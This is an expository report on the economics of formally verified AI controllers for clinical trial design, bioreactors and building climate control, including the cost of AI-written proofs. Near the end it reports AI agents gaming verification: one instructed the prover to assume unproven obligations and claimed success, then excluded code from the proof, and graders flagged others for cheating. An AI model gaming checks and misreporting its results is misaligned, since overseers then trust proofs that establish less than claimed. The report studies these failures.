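Standard formulas are less reliable for *response-adaptive* trials, which send more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. *Familywise error control in multi-armed response-adaptive trials* (2018) notes that researchers have usually relied on simulations, or on formulas that are accurate only for large samples, to show that a trial stays within the cap. Neither method guarantees that it will, particularly in a small trial.

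*A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025) reports false positive rates for a small trial (n = 50) of two treatments that both succeed 30% of the time. Under one adaptive rule, the large-sample test gave a false positive 6.4% of the time, while two exact tests stayed below 5%, at 4.5% and 2.3%. But when one treatment succeeded 60% of the time and the other 30%, the exact tests detected the difference in 54% and 51% of cases, compared with 62% for the large-sample test. A company that switched to one of these proven tests would therefore need more patients to keep the same chance of detecting a real difference.

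Simulation has a different weakness because it covers only the cases someone chose to simulate. In 2019 draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it was common to simulate a grid of plausible values and argue from all the results that the error rate probably stays within the cap. European regulators were stricter. According to a 2018 account that Yang and colleagues quote, a company needed a special reason to use a design whose error control rested only on simulation, particularly if a design with a mathematical proof was available.

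Yang and colleagues developed a way to prove what happens between the simulated points. Let f(θ) be the false-positive rate when the true effect is θ. For a trial that produces a single normally distributed result, with effects measured in standard errors, their bound on the rate a small distance v away simplifies to

f(θ + v) ≤ exp(−(√(−ln f(θ)) − v/√2)²)

If the rate is 2% at a simulated point, it is at most 2.6% a tenth of a standard error away. (For a simple test, the actual rate there is 2.5%.) To keep the rate below 2.5% over that distance, the design has to aim for about 1.9% at the simulated point.

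The program then uses the simulations to set the threshold. Suppose it simulates 999 trials of a useless drug and ranks them from most to least extreme. One more trial is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions, so it has a 2.5% chance of being more extreme than the 25th. To cover the neighbouring effects as well, the program uses the 18th as the threshold. It repeats this at every grid point and adopts the strictest threshold it finds.

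Yang and colleagues applied the method to a four-arm trial that could drop treatments midway. The trial used *Bayesian* statistics, which start with an estimate of how likely each treatment is to work and update it as results arrive. Yang and colleagues proved that the false-positive rate was at most 2.5% for all success rates between roughly a quarter and three quarters. They estimated the actual rate at about 2.3%, so the proof made the test only slightly stricter than necessary.

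They also examined a Bayesian *basket trial*, which tests one drug in several groups of patients at once. This trial had four groups of 35. Its designers had tuned it for the case where the drug works in no group, and in that case the error rate was low. But the statistical model lets results in one group influence the estimates for the others. If the drug works well in one group, it can appear to work in the other three even if it doesn't, and for some combinations of effects across the groups, the bound on the error rate reached 60%. Mapping the bound took 7.34 trillion simulated trials, which ran in four hours on one graphics processor.

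The worst combinations matched scenarios the trial's designers had already simulated, so an experienced statistician could have found them without a proof. A proof would be worth more for a design that an AI found by searching millions of possible rules. Yang and colleagues point out that optimising a design against the points people check can move its errors to unchecked ones.

### Computer-checked trial designs

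*StatClaim* (Manathunga, 2026) presents a language for writing trial plans whose error rates can be verified by Lean, a proof-checking program. The parts correspond to those of the gatekeeper, with the assumed pattern of patients' outcomes as the world model, the error cap as the specification, and Lean as the proof checker. Random assignment ensures that the groups differ only by chance, so part of this world model is true by construction, which is impossible for a power grid. Other assumptions can still fail. For example, if patients who join later are healthier and the design gives most of them the new drug, their better health may look like an effect of the drug.

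Manathunga verified 102 small-trial designs that a statistician published in 1989. In one, doctors treat nine patients and stop if nobody responds. Otherwise they treat 15 more, and the drug passes if at least three of the 24 respond. A drug with a true response rate of 5% passes 9.3% of the time, within the design's cap of 10%, and one with a rate of 25% passes 90.3% of the time. All 102 designs met their targets, so the proofs increased confidence in them but didn't improve any.

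Lean could prove much less about a large modern trial. Manathunga encoded the main tests from AstraZeneca's plan for comparing two inhaled treatments for chronic lung disease, with 500 patients in each group. Lean checked the rule for moving from one test to the next, on the assumption that each test keeps its error rate within bounds. That assumption came from the statistical literature and holds only approximately, for large samples. Manathunga also had to assume that higher scores on a symptom scale were better, because neither the plan nor the trial protocol specified whether higher or lower was better. If higher scores mean worse symptoms, the plan as encoded tests the wrong hypothesis.

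AI could write such plans faster, but it could also introduce mistakes of this kind. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one AI agent turned the rules on who may join a trial into a formal specification, and another wrote a program to meet it. The program could pass verification through trivial shortcuts, even when the two agents understood the rules differently. For instance, if every possible program satisfies the specification, the proof will always be valid.

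Even a correct proof about a trial's design doesn't show that the drug works or that enough patients will enrol. Manathunga notes that it also doesn't show that the patients resemble those in the model, or that the researchers chose what to measure before they saw results.

### What a day of trial time is worth

The economic case for faster trials depends mainly on getting a drug to market sooner. To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a drug would eventually earn a profit of £300 million a year, or about £820,000 a day. Launching a day earlier is worth less than that because sales of a new drug take time to build up. If profit grows steadily for five years and the patent expires ten years after launch, the extra day is worth about £650,000, discounted at 10%. If the drug also has a 40% chance of failing its final trial, the expected value before the trial is about £390,000 a day.

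If a proof saved the company 30 days by making a further round of simulations unnecessary, the time saved would be worth about £12 million, enough to pay for a great deal of computing. This could happen fairly often, since regulators asked for extra simulations or scenarios in three of the five case studies in a 2021 FDA report that Yang and colleagues cite. However, the company would gain nothing if it spent those 30 days waiting for hospitals to join the trial anyway.

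Conventional adaptive methods can save more. If enrolment takes two years, the δ = −½ boundary ends it a year early in 31% of trials of a drug that works as hoped. Averaged over all such trials, this saves 113 days, worth about £74 million. The company may still have to follow patients for longer to learn about side effects, which would reduce the gain. The estimated value of a verified design should include only the time it saves beyond what conventional methods save.

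### How a fed-batch bioreactor works

A bioreactor is a tank of liquid in which living cells make a product, such as a vaccine or an antibody. In a *fed-batch* process, operators start with cells in a partly filled tank, add concentrated nutrients over the following days, and harvest everything at the end. They control the temperature, acidity, oxygen, stirring and feed. Simple controllers can hold the first few steady, but feeding takes more planning because cells starve if they get too little sugar and can produce waste that slows their growth if they get too much.

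Suppose the sugar level must stay between 1 and 5 grams per litre and is now 3. The operator sets the feed once a day and expects the cells to use 4 grams per litre by tomorrow. If that estimate could be wrong by 25% either way, the cells will use between 3 and 5 grams per litre. Adding 4 grams per litre at a steady rate then leaves between 2 and 4, which is within the limits.

If the estimate could be wrong by more than 50%, no feed rate is provably safe. With a 60% error, the cells might use anywhere from 1.6 to 6.4 grams, and any feed rate high enough to prevent starvation at the high end allows too much sugar at the low end. If the operator measures and adjusts every six hours instead, the cells use only 0.4 to 1.6 grams between measurements, which solves the problem, so a faster sensor may be worth more than a better controller.

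### Why living cells are hard to model soundly

Errors in predicting cell growth compound over time. A culture that grows at 3% an hour becomes about 37 times larger in five days. If the true rate is between 2.7% and 3.3%, the culture could become 26 to 52 times larger. Regular measurements keep this error from building up, but the growth rate can also change during a batch as the cells age or waste accumulates.

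HASH's supply-chain report for ARIA describes products made by living cells as far more sensitive to process conditions than ordinary chemical drugs. Their yields vary, and production is hard to move between sites. A model that is sound for one tank may therefore not be sound for a larger one.

Proving anything about the quality of the product is harder still. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Study Group Final Report*, on a week-long project with AstraZeneca, says that understanding how bioreactor settings affect a drug's amount and quality is a major and "mostly unsolved" challenge. ARIA's criteria for choosing an application require that scientists understand the process in principle. Bioreactors may meet that requirement for sugar and oxygen levels, but they seem to fail it for quality, the property that matters most to patients.

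In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to choose antibiotic doses and proved a property of it which implies that its doses never take a patient above the upper treatment limit, however long the treatment lasts. They trained it on synthetic data made to resemble clinicians' decisions, so the result is still some way from use on a ward. Their model of the patient is also simpler than a model of a bioreactor would be, because it has to track a drug in one body rather than a growing population of cells.

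### What better control of a bioreactor could earn

The closest use case to a verified bioreactor controller in the supply-chain report is the "Golden Batch". An AI system learns from past batches which settings gave the best results, and a safety layer rejects any recommendation outside the manufacturer's validated limits. The report cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that such methods raise yields by 10% and reduce batch rejections by 30%. The estimate covers Golden Batch methods in general, whether or not they involve AI or a proof.

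Suppose, for illustration, that a plant makes 50 batches a year, worth £2 million each, and rejects 5% of them. Reducing rejections by 30% saves three quarters of a batch a year, worth £1.5 million. Raising the yield by 10% adds £9.5 million a year, but only if the company can sell the extra product. A company that already meets demand saves only some materials and production time.

The plant could measure the gain in yield fairly quickly. If yields vary from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 10%, about 16 batches under each controller would give it an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. It would need about 2,800 batches under each, or more than 50 years' production, to have the same chance of detecting a fall in rejections from 5% to 3.5%. A proof would be most useful against rare failures like these, but the plant would have to estimate the saving almost entirely from a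 model.

The same problem limits how far experience can build trust. Cell & Gene (2026) describes a *digital twin*, a model that runs alongside a real bioreactor. If a batch starts to fall behind, the twin suggests a correction, such as a change in nutrients, and the manufacturer compares the result with the twin's forecast of what would have happened without it. Over many batches, this builds confidence in handling common problems, but because the forecast also comes from the twin, a forecasting error could make a useless correction look successful.

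### Why a new controller takes time to approve

A drug manufacturer has to *validate* its process, which means showing that the process reliably makes an acceptable product within stated limits. Regulators approve the drug together with the way it is made. A controller that adjusts the feed within those limits may need little new evidence, but one that raises yields by going outside them may need new test batches and approval for the change. These requirements particularly affect verified controllers, because much of their expected value comes from running closer to a limit or moving it.

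Delay reduces the return even if approval is certain. Suppose a controller would save £1.5 million a year for ten years, worth £9.2 million today at a 10% discount rate. If validation and approval take the first two of those years, the value falls to £6.6 million, before counting the cost of the extra batches and paperwork.

If the manufacturer could retrain the AI behind a gatekeeper without a new proof, as with the tank, the gatekeeper could shorten later delays. But this would save time only if regulators did not count retraining as a new process.

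The FDA has already acted against a manufacturer that used AI without validating it. *When AI Writes the Master Batch Record* (2026) describes the warning letter sent that April to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic products. The company had used an AI agent to write its product specifications, operating procedures and batch records. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, so the case is weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a careful manufacturer with a proof. It does show that a company that uses AI must still do the usual validation.

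The FDA has proposed a pilot programme on using AI to optimise early-phase clinical trials. Lindus Health, which runs trials for drug developers, supports the pilot in *An AI pilot is only as good as the data pipeline*. It argues that the FDA should hold both the drug developer and the company running the trial accountable for the AI, a position it describes as uncommon. Such a rule would give both companies a reason to pay for better assurance.

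### ARIA's trial and biomanufacturing projects

The August 2024 call from Dalrymple's programme listed "dynamic optimisation of clinical trials" and tuning bioreactors among the areas ARIA was exploring. In one of the resulting projects, Lindus Health is working with Nobuko Yoshida's research group at the University of Oxford. According to Lindus Health (2025), the project aims to build a system that recommends good practice to trial designers, with mathematically proven safeguards. The company expects the system to substantially reduce set-up times and costs, but its announcement gives no figures.

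AstraZeneca is working with the University of Birmingham on a project. The university's *Safeguarded AI TA3* lists it as active and funded by ARIA, running from January 2025 to November 2027. The end date is 20 months after the first phase of ARIA's application projects was due to finish. The entry gives no topic, budget or results, so it does not show whether the project concerns trials, bioreactors or something else.

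The programme has since made cybersecurity its initial focus. In the 2026 thesis that replaced Dalrymple's, Ammann still names clinical trial design as an area where the benefits could reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but mentions bioreactors only in an appendix of possible applications.

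## Building and validating a formal model of a physical system

Every gain estimated so far depends on a world model, which the operator has to pay for before the controller saves anything. The heated tank's model was one line of algebra, but an office building in California took 79 days of modelling work, and the resulting model was good enough for ordinary MPC but not for a proof. Most of the measured figures for modelling effort come from the heating and cooling of buildings, where a few research teams have recorded their working time.

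### The steps and who does them

| Step | Who usually does it | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set the boundary | Control engineers and plant operators | The number of outside influences that matter |
| Choose the structure | Control engineers and process scientists | How well anyone understands the process |
| Gather data | Technicians, IT staff and operators | Missing sensors, access rights, disturbance to production |
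| Estimate parameters | Modellers | How much the recorded data vary |
| Bound what is unknown | Modellers and process experts | How rare the worst cases are |
| Test against the real system | Modellers, operators and outside assessors | How low a failure rate the tests must support |
| Maintain the model | Plant engineers | How often the equipment or its use changes |

*Field demonstration and implementation analysis of model predictive control* (Blum, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes most of this work for an office in Berkeley with 6,038 square metres of floor space. The model's *boundary* enclosed the rooms, walls and air-handling equipment, while separate forecasts supplied the weather and the heat from people and computers. In a model meant for a proof, everything outside the boundary needs a range of possible values, like the tank's w. A narrow boundary makes the model cheaper to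 build, but those ranges then have to cover more.

The model has a "grey-box" structure, which combines physical equations with numbers estimated from data. Walls resist the flow of heat and rooms store it, so a few resistances and capacities can represent a whole building. Most such studies also treat the heating and cooling equipment as if it responded instantly, because it settles much faster than the building. This simplification is harmless when the aim is comfort, but it could be dangerous in a proof about the tank, because a thick heating element stays hot after the power goes off.

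The data came from five kinds of source, each with its own access arrangements, format and gaps. The outdoor temperature sensors on the roof differed from one another by up to 4 °C, and by day they read up to 5 °C higher than the campus weather station, probably because of the sun. At a typical operating point, a 3 °C error in the temperature of the air entering a cooling unit would cause an error in the unit's estimated cooling equal to 26% of its capacity. Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024) report in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* that several research teams spent far more effort on data access and on relations with building staff and occupants than on their algorithms.

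Engineers also have to vary a system's inputs to learn how it responds, and its users may not allow that. *A Bootstrapped Automated Pipeline for Developing Model Predictive Controllers for Non-domestic Buildings* (Khatavkar, Rockett et al., 2025) mentions an earlier experiment in which rooms got as hot as 35 °C.

Without such variation, the parameters can be badly wrong. Mulayim and colleagues fitted similar equations to the same house twice, using different methods and data from different winters. The first fit put the resistance to heat loss at 2.04 °C per kilowatt and the second put it at 1.07, which implies that the house loses heat to the outdoors almost twice as fast. The second fit made up part of the difference by setting the temperature of the house's thermal mass at 26 °C instead of 21 °C. Both models were good enough to save energy, but a proof would need parameter ranges wide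 enough to include the true values. A model can also fit past data well and still be wrong about the effects of the controller's actions. The team rejected some versions of the second model that predicted temperatures better, because those versions seemed to greatly underestimate the effect of the heating.

*Bounding the unknown* is the step that ordinary MPC can mostly skip. Suppose engineers record the tank's w every minute for a week and use the largest of the 10,080 values as the limit. Even if nothing about the tank changes, the next value has a 1 in 10,081 chance of exceeding that limit, so they should expect about 52 breaches a year. Physical limits are more reliable. If the inlet pipe can pass at most 5 litres a minute into a 1,000-litre tank, and the liquid arrives at 10 °C or warmer, a surge can cool an 85 °C tank by at most about 0.4 °C in a minute. That bound needs no statistics,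 but it no longer holds if someone fits a wider pipe. (These figures are illustrative.)

To test their controller, Blum and colleagues first let it run for long periods without acting on its decisions, then switched between it and the old controls roughly every week. The live test is essential because a new controller takes a system into states that the old one avoided. *Very Exciting* (2026) reports that simple linear models of buildings, each fitted to a month of data, had an average error of 0.10 °C in normal operation but 0.66 °C under model predictive control. An error margin of 0.5 °C, five times the normal average, would have been too small.

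The model needs continual maintenance because people move partitions, change the shading and use rooms differently. In Berkeley, even new air filters changed the fan model. Blum and colleagues had the software re-estimate parameters every 24 hours. That suits MPC, but a proof based on one day's parameters does not cover new ones. A verified controller would need either a new proof every day or a single proof for every value the parameters might take, and the single proof would require the controller to act more cautiously.

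### What modelling has cost

*Model Predictive Climate Control of a Swiss Office Building* (2016) describes a seven-month test of model predictive control in a fully occupied building. The controller worked reliably and kept people comfortable. Simulations suggested that it was clearly better than the previous controls on both energy and comfort, and Blum and colleagues list its energy saving as 17%. But Sturzenegger and colleagues, who ran the test, concluded that for similar buildings the initial investment was "likely too high" to justify by lower running costs alone.

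According to Blum and colleagues, the Swiss cost-benefit analysis estimated the cost of sensors and data services but not the labour of building the model. The Swiss team considered that labour the largest uncertainty in the total cost and probably the most decisive barrier. Its conclusion was unfavourable even without a firm figure for what may be the largest cost.

Blum and colleagues estimated the labour for their own project:

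| Task | Person-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, including data and new sensors | 70 | 29% |
| Model | 79 | 33% |
| Controller software | 30 | 13% |
| Deployment, including testing and work with building staff | 60 | 25% |
| **Total** | **239** | |

This was the first such installation for most of the team, so later ones should be quicker. But the software figure excludes the work of creating the free toolkit they used.

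Other sources give much higher, second-hand figures for modelling's share. Khatavkar and colleagues write that people typically cite it as about 75% of an MPC project's budget, and Blum and colleagues mention an earlier estimate of 70%. The share also depends on what else a team counts. At the house that Mulayim and colleagues studied, the first MPC installation took about 190 days of a doctoral student's time, of which fitting the models took 20, or 11%. Another 150 days went on databases, software and sensors that the team would not have to set up again, and if those days are excluded, modelling's share rises to half.

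If an engineer costs $1,000 a day and heating and cooling the Berkeley office costs $65,000 a year (both figures are illustrative), the 239 days of labour cost $239,000. MPC cut energy use by about 40% in the trial. Over a full year, that would save $26,000, repaying the labour in about nine years. But the trial took place in a mild autumn, and a review of 56 field tests by Henze and colleagues found that advanced control typically saves 15–25%. At 20%, repaying the labour would take about 18 years.

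MPC compares even less favorably with the best alternative. Henze and colleagues report that the Berkeley site's engineers later programmed simple rules that imitated the MPC and captured much of its saving. If the rules capture 70% of a $13,000 annual saving, MPC adds only $3,900 a year. Over ten years, discounted at 10%, that is worth about $24,000, enough to pay for 24 of the 239 days. However, the engineers had the MPC to copy, so some of its cost should be counted as the cost of finding the rules.

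None of these models came with a sound bound on its errors. A verified controller would therefore cost at least as much as these models did, and its operator would also have to pay for the proof and the specification.

### Why failure-free testing supports only weak claims

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for N hours without a failure is e^(−λN). After N hours without a failure, an engineer can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have given such a run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that the engineer cannot reject satisfies e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λN = ln 20, or about 3, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/N per hour.

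A year of continuous operation without a failure is 8,760 hours, which supports a claim of at most one failure in about 2,900 hours, or four months. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million hours takes 3 million failure-free hours, which is 342 years for one unit or nearly three and a half years for a hundred units. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. For the tank, showing that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 failure-free tank-years.

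Even these totals assume that all the units are alike, work in the same conditions and never change. A software update or a new heating element could restart the count. A hundred tanks in one factory may also share a weakness that a few mild years would not reveal, such as a pump that fails only in an unusually cold winter.

With a world model, engineers can also check whether each reading falls within the range the model allows, which would expose the tank's stronger heating element long before an accident. But if no check fails, the 3/N limit applies to model errors as it does to accidents. Reading the thermometer every second instead of every minute gives 60 times as many checks, but a year without a failed check would still show only that the model is wrong less than about three times a year. To support a much lower rate, engineers need knowledge from outside the test, such as the size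 of the inlet pipe.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved into the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular software-testing library, makes this objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds says of combining a world model, a specification and a verifier that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't matter.

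Another critic, Andrew Dickson, points to the Perseverance rover. Engineers proved that its landing software was free of certain faults, but they proved nothing about the physical process of landing on Mars. Dickson also argues that a guarantee about the world needs detailed and complete data on its starting conditions.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to both critics, mainly by arguing that a sound over-approximation, such as the tank's model, does not have to be exact and that the starting conditions can also be a range. This is correct, but the range has to include the true values and still be narrow enough to be useful. With rooftop sensors that read up to 5 °C high or 4 °C low, a sound model would have to allow for errors of that size, which are far larger than the half-degree margin that made the tank profitable.

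Ammann's examples show both difficulties. One is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had certified a limit on its error. The other is a check on whether a virus could infect people. It would test each viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This avoids simulating a whole body, but Ammann accepts that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The factory equivalent would be a controller that rejects profitable settings because its model cannot rule out harm.

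The second reply is that monitoring the running system will reveal a poor model in time for a backup to take over. There is some support for this from Berkeley, where a simple watchdog program restored the old controls after ten minutes when the MPC's database server failed. But it was checking for a lost connection, which is easier to detect than a wrong model. When a compressor became unavailable, the researchers had to correct the controller's limits by hand.

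Monitoring is useful even when a controller has a formal guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model. A commenter on Ammann's post disagrees, calling monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The controller's real-world safety rests partly on the monitor, so engineers have to test that too. Suppose the model becomes dangerously wrong once every ten years and the monitor catches 99% of such cases in time. An undetected error would then occur about once in 1,000 years. By the 3/N rule, engineers could support the 99% figure by deliberately introducing 300 faults and showing that the monitor catches them all. This is feasible on a test rig and far quicker than waiting for real faults, but it covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of.

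The third reply is that many AI systems can share one model, which spreads its cost. The evidence from buildings suggests two limits. First, a new AI may take the plant into states where nobody has tested the model, as MPC did when the average error rose from 0.10 °C to 0.66 °C. The operator then has to pay for new tests or keep the AI within the tested region, which makes the AI less valuable. Second, an unverified controller may need no such model, so sharing the model reduces the extra cost of the verified system but doesn't eliminate it.

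Reusing a model across similar sites could save more. In *Very Exciting*, one neural network, pretrained on data in which the control inputs were deliberately ramped up and down, gave the lowest running cost in 25 of 32 buildings. This is encouraging for cheap MPC, but low average cost does not show that the network's error stays within a limit in any particular building.

Ammann restricts the approach to well-understood, predictable areas, much as ARIA's criteria do. The same commenter complains that advocates choose such closed areas when they discuss feasibility, but talk about powerful AI in general when they argue that guarantees are important. This complaint doesn't matter to an operator, who needs a model of only one plant.

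On balance, the critics are right that the proof leaves the hardest question open, but moving the difficulty into an explicit model still has some value. Ammann points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are written down where other people can inspect them. A list of threats, which Hatfield-Dodds prefers, would also do that, with less work. The proof adds assurance that nothing else *within the model* can cause the harm.

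### A world model for less than a particle collider

Dalrymple originally had a far larger model in mind. The Open Agency Architecture called for a simulation so accurate that an AI proved safe inside it would also behave safely in the real world. According to an online explanation that Dalrymple proofread, he agreed that this would be one of humanity's most significant science projects but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The explanation includes no budget and rests on the argument that people have already built Microsoft Flight Simulator, and that an AI capable of writing such games would find it only a little harder to extract the necessary knowledge from two million scientific papers.

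One critic found it very implausible that building a good enough simulation would be as easy as building the collider. Another asked how the model would handle computers. If an AI's action might exploit an unknown software flaw, the model has to include every such flaw or treat all software as suspect, and the latter would permit the AI to do very little. Replacing ordinary computers with formally verified ones would avoid the problem, but the comparison would then have to include that cost. The explanation's co-author later regretted that after two years there was still no public prototype, even for a simple video game.

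The measured costs also make the estimate look optimistic. If the budget is $5 billion and a day of modelling costs $1,000 (both illustrative figures), the money pays for five million days, or about 63,000 models like the one for the Berkeley office. This does not refute Dalrymple, because a world model would not describe every building separately and AI would do much of the work. But the Berkeley model had no sound error bounds, and the budget leaves nothing for testing or upkeep. A flight simulator is a poor guide to either, because it only has to seem realistic to the player.

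The collider comparison matters only for this original plan. The case for a single verified plant does not depend on it.

### AI-drafted models

Ammann hopes modelling will become cheaper, largely because AI assistants could draft parts of a model, suggest changes and look for cases its builders have missed. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but thought the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. AI has since become much better at proofs, so modelling is an even larger share of the remaining work.

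Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes a way to automate it. When an agent enters unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would:

1. suggest a specification, based on people's instructions or the agent's first observations;
2. write a world model in a formal language such as PRISM, which describes systems that involve chance;
3. pass it to a model checker, a program that tests it against the specification and may return counterexamples;
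4. revise the model and use it to work out how to act.

The agent would then act, collect new observations and start again. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no measurements of how well the loop works.

Only the last stage, in which the agent acts and observes, tests the model against the world. The model checker can show that a draft contradicts itself or breaks the specification, but a draft that passes both checks can still be false. Delgrange describes a warehouse delivery robot that finds a rarely used shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange proposes treating such a route as uncertified until the agent has enough data. That is sensible, but somebody still has to collect the data, and the robot can't use the shortcut in the meantime.

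Khatavkar and colleagues automated the drafting in another way and tested it, though only on a simulated building. Their software starts with a crude model from a single quick test, uses it to control the building, and then evolves better models from the data. The occupants would stay comfortable throughout, and no specialist would have to write equations. But the software selects models by how well they predict, so the models' errors still have no proven limit.

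On the Berkeley figures, if AI did 90% of both the modelling and the software work, the total would fall from 239 days to about 141. Most of the remaining time would go on sensors, data, building staff and tests on the real equipment. AI could shorten some of that too, for instance by cleaning data or choosing more informative experiments. But if testing were the only evidence, supporting a failure rate of one in a million hours would still take 3 million hours without a failure.

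Faster drafting also gives people more to check. Ammann wants human experts to stay in charge of the modelling and to be able to audit the result, because an AI that wrote the whole model could make mistakes or deliberately leave something out. For example, if an AI drafts a model in an hour and an expert needs 20 days to audit it, the operator still has to pay for 20 days of the expert's time.

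## Proving safety and paying for it in lost performance

Once an operator has a world model, someone still has to prove that the controller is safe within it. The operator pays for the labour and computing this takes. The proof also reduces output, because the controller may only do what the proof allows. Labour and computing have become much cheaper since 2014, but the lost output can still exceed the controller's entire gain.

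### What a proof cost when people wrote it

The usual reference for the cost of formal verification is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. (A kernel is the program that shares a computer's memory and processor among all the others.) *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports that the team spent 2.2 person-years writing the kernel and 20.5 proving that the code meets its specification. About 11 of the 20.5 went into the proof for this kernel and nine into general tools. Code and proof together cost $362 a line, or a little over $3 million in all. With the tools in place, the team expected a second kernel to cost $127 a line.

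That was cheap for the level of assurance. Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security certification, and that level requires less assurance than seL4's proof provides.

Keeping the proofs up to date took a lot of work, though. A small optimisation that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A redesign of the scheduler, the part that decides which program runs next, took nine person-months to prove. Another change touched less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year, because it broke assumptions that proofs all over the kernel relied on. A plant that replaces equipment every year would face this kind of work repeatedly.

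### What AI-written proofs cost in 2026

The closest recent comparison is xv6, a teaching kernel of similar size. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying it in 102 days, with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code writing the proofs. That time includes building the logical framework from scratch.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
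| Lines of code | about 8,700 | 6,657 |
| Labour on the proof | 20.5 person-years | about 0.6 person-years, if both worked full time |
| AI charges | none | under $3,000 by subscription, about $104,000 if metered |
| Cost of the proof per line of code | about $327 | about $12 to $27 |
| Re-proving after a small change | 2–3 days | 35 minutes of agent time (median) |

The costs per line are calculated using seL4's implied labour rate of about $139,000 a person-year for both projects. They exclude the cost of the cloud computers that the xv6 project rented.

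The metered figure accounts for how much computing the agents used, which a flat-rate subscription price does not reflect. The agents read 174 billion tokens (fragments of words), nearly all of it text stored from earlier steps, and wrote 235 million. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), which reports a 2,000-line mathematical proof for about $140, lists Claude Opus 4.6 prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, the xv6 bill would be about $104,000, assuming stored text costs a tenth of the normal reading price.

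The two proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores running at once and extends down to the bytes that the hardware executes. It does not show that the system will ever respond or that one program cannot leak data to another. The agents also needed expert direction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, and the longer ones told the agents which abstractions to use.

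In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote and verified security software. Three modules took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI charges. One of them took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for the same work. Philipp estimates a saving of 20 to 40 times from this single comparison, but calls it illustrative. For most of the modules, the proofs show only that the program never fails with an error such as an overflow, which is much weaker than proving that it computes the right answer.

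The cost of proving a small piece of critical software has fallen by a factor of roughly 10 to 40. Routine re-proving now takes under an hour instead of days, although the longest xv6 update took 12 hours of agent time.

### How often AI-written proofs succeed

An AI's success at writing proofs depends on how much of the work people have already done. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) took 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from a library for reasoning about concurrent programs, deleted the human proofs and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new ones. It proved every lemma in 380 hours of model time, 79% of them at the first attempt. But experts had already worked out which lemmas were true and how they fitted together.

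Agents do worse when they have to find that structure themselves. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents specifications for 43 software repositories and 90 minutes per repository to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 repositories, and ten were not completed by any agent. Failed attempts usually lacked a shared *invariant*, a fact that stays true however long the program runs and that many of the proofs need. The relevant figure for an operator is 27 out of 43, because a safety proof with a missing step does not establish safety.

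Since then, progress on this benchmark has mostly meant lower costs. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) cut costs by up to 31% compared with the strongest rival method by saving expensive reasoning for the hard steps. Their system solved 60.5% of the version of *Vero* in which the code already exists, against 25 of the 43 (58.1%) for the best agent in the original tests.

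A few hard steps also account for most of the cost. In *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026), the AI charge for proving a single obligation averaged $0.36 on one set of programs and $1.03 on another, but the medians were only $0.07 and $0.37. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a small model that can run on a company's own computers proved about 52% of the seL4 theorems in its test. Such a model could matter to an operator that won't send its designs to an AI provider. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a different kind of proof for physical systems, in which a neural network learns the barrier certificate at the center of the proof.

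Agents also cheat. When Philipp's agent could not prove some obligations, it instructed the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned that, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof. In *Vero*, the grader rejected 14% of the best agent's unfinished specifications as cheating. A proof checker does not detect when a proof establishes less than the customer wanted, so a person still has to read what the agent proved and what it assumed.

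For a verified controller, proving the software correct may now cost less than building the model. Suppose the gatekeeper and backup controller together have 2,000 lines of code, and a day of modelling costs $1,000. At $27 a line, proving the code would cost $54,000, while the 79 days of modelling at the Berkeley office would cost $79,000. The software proof shows only that the code does what its designers intended, so someone also has to prove that the physical process stays safe under its control.

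### How a barrier certificate works

A *barrier certificate* is a function B that gives every state of the system a number. It separates safe states from unsafe ones, and the system's motion never crosses from one side to the other. It has to meet three conditions:

- B is zero or less in every state where the system might start.
- B is greater than zero in every unsafe state.
- If B is zero or less now, it is still zero or less one step later, whatever disturbance the model allows.

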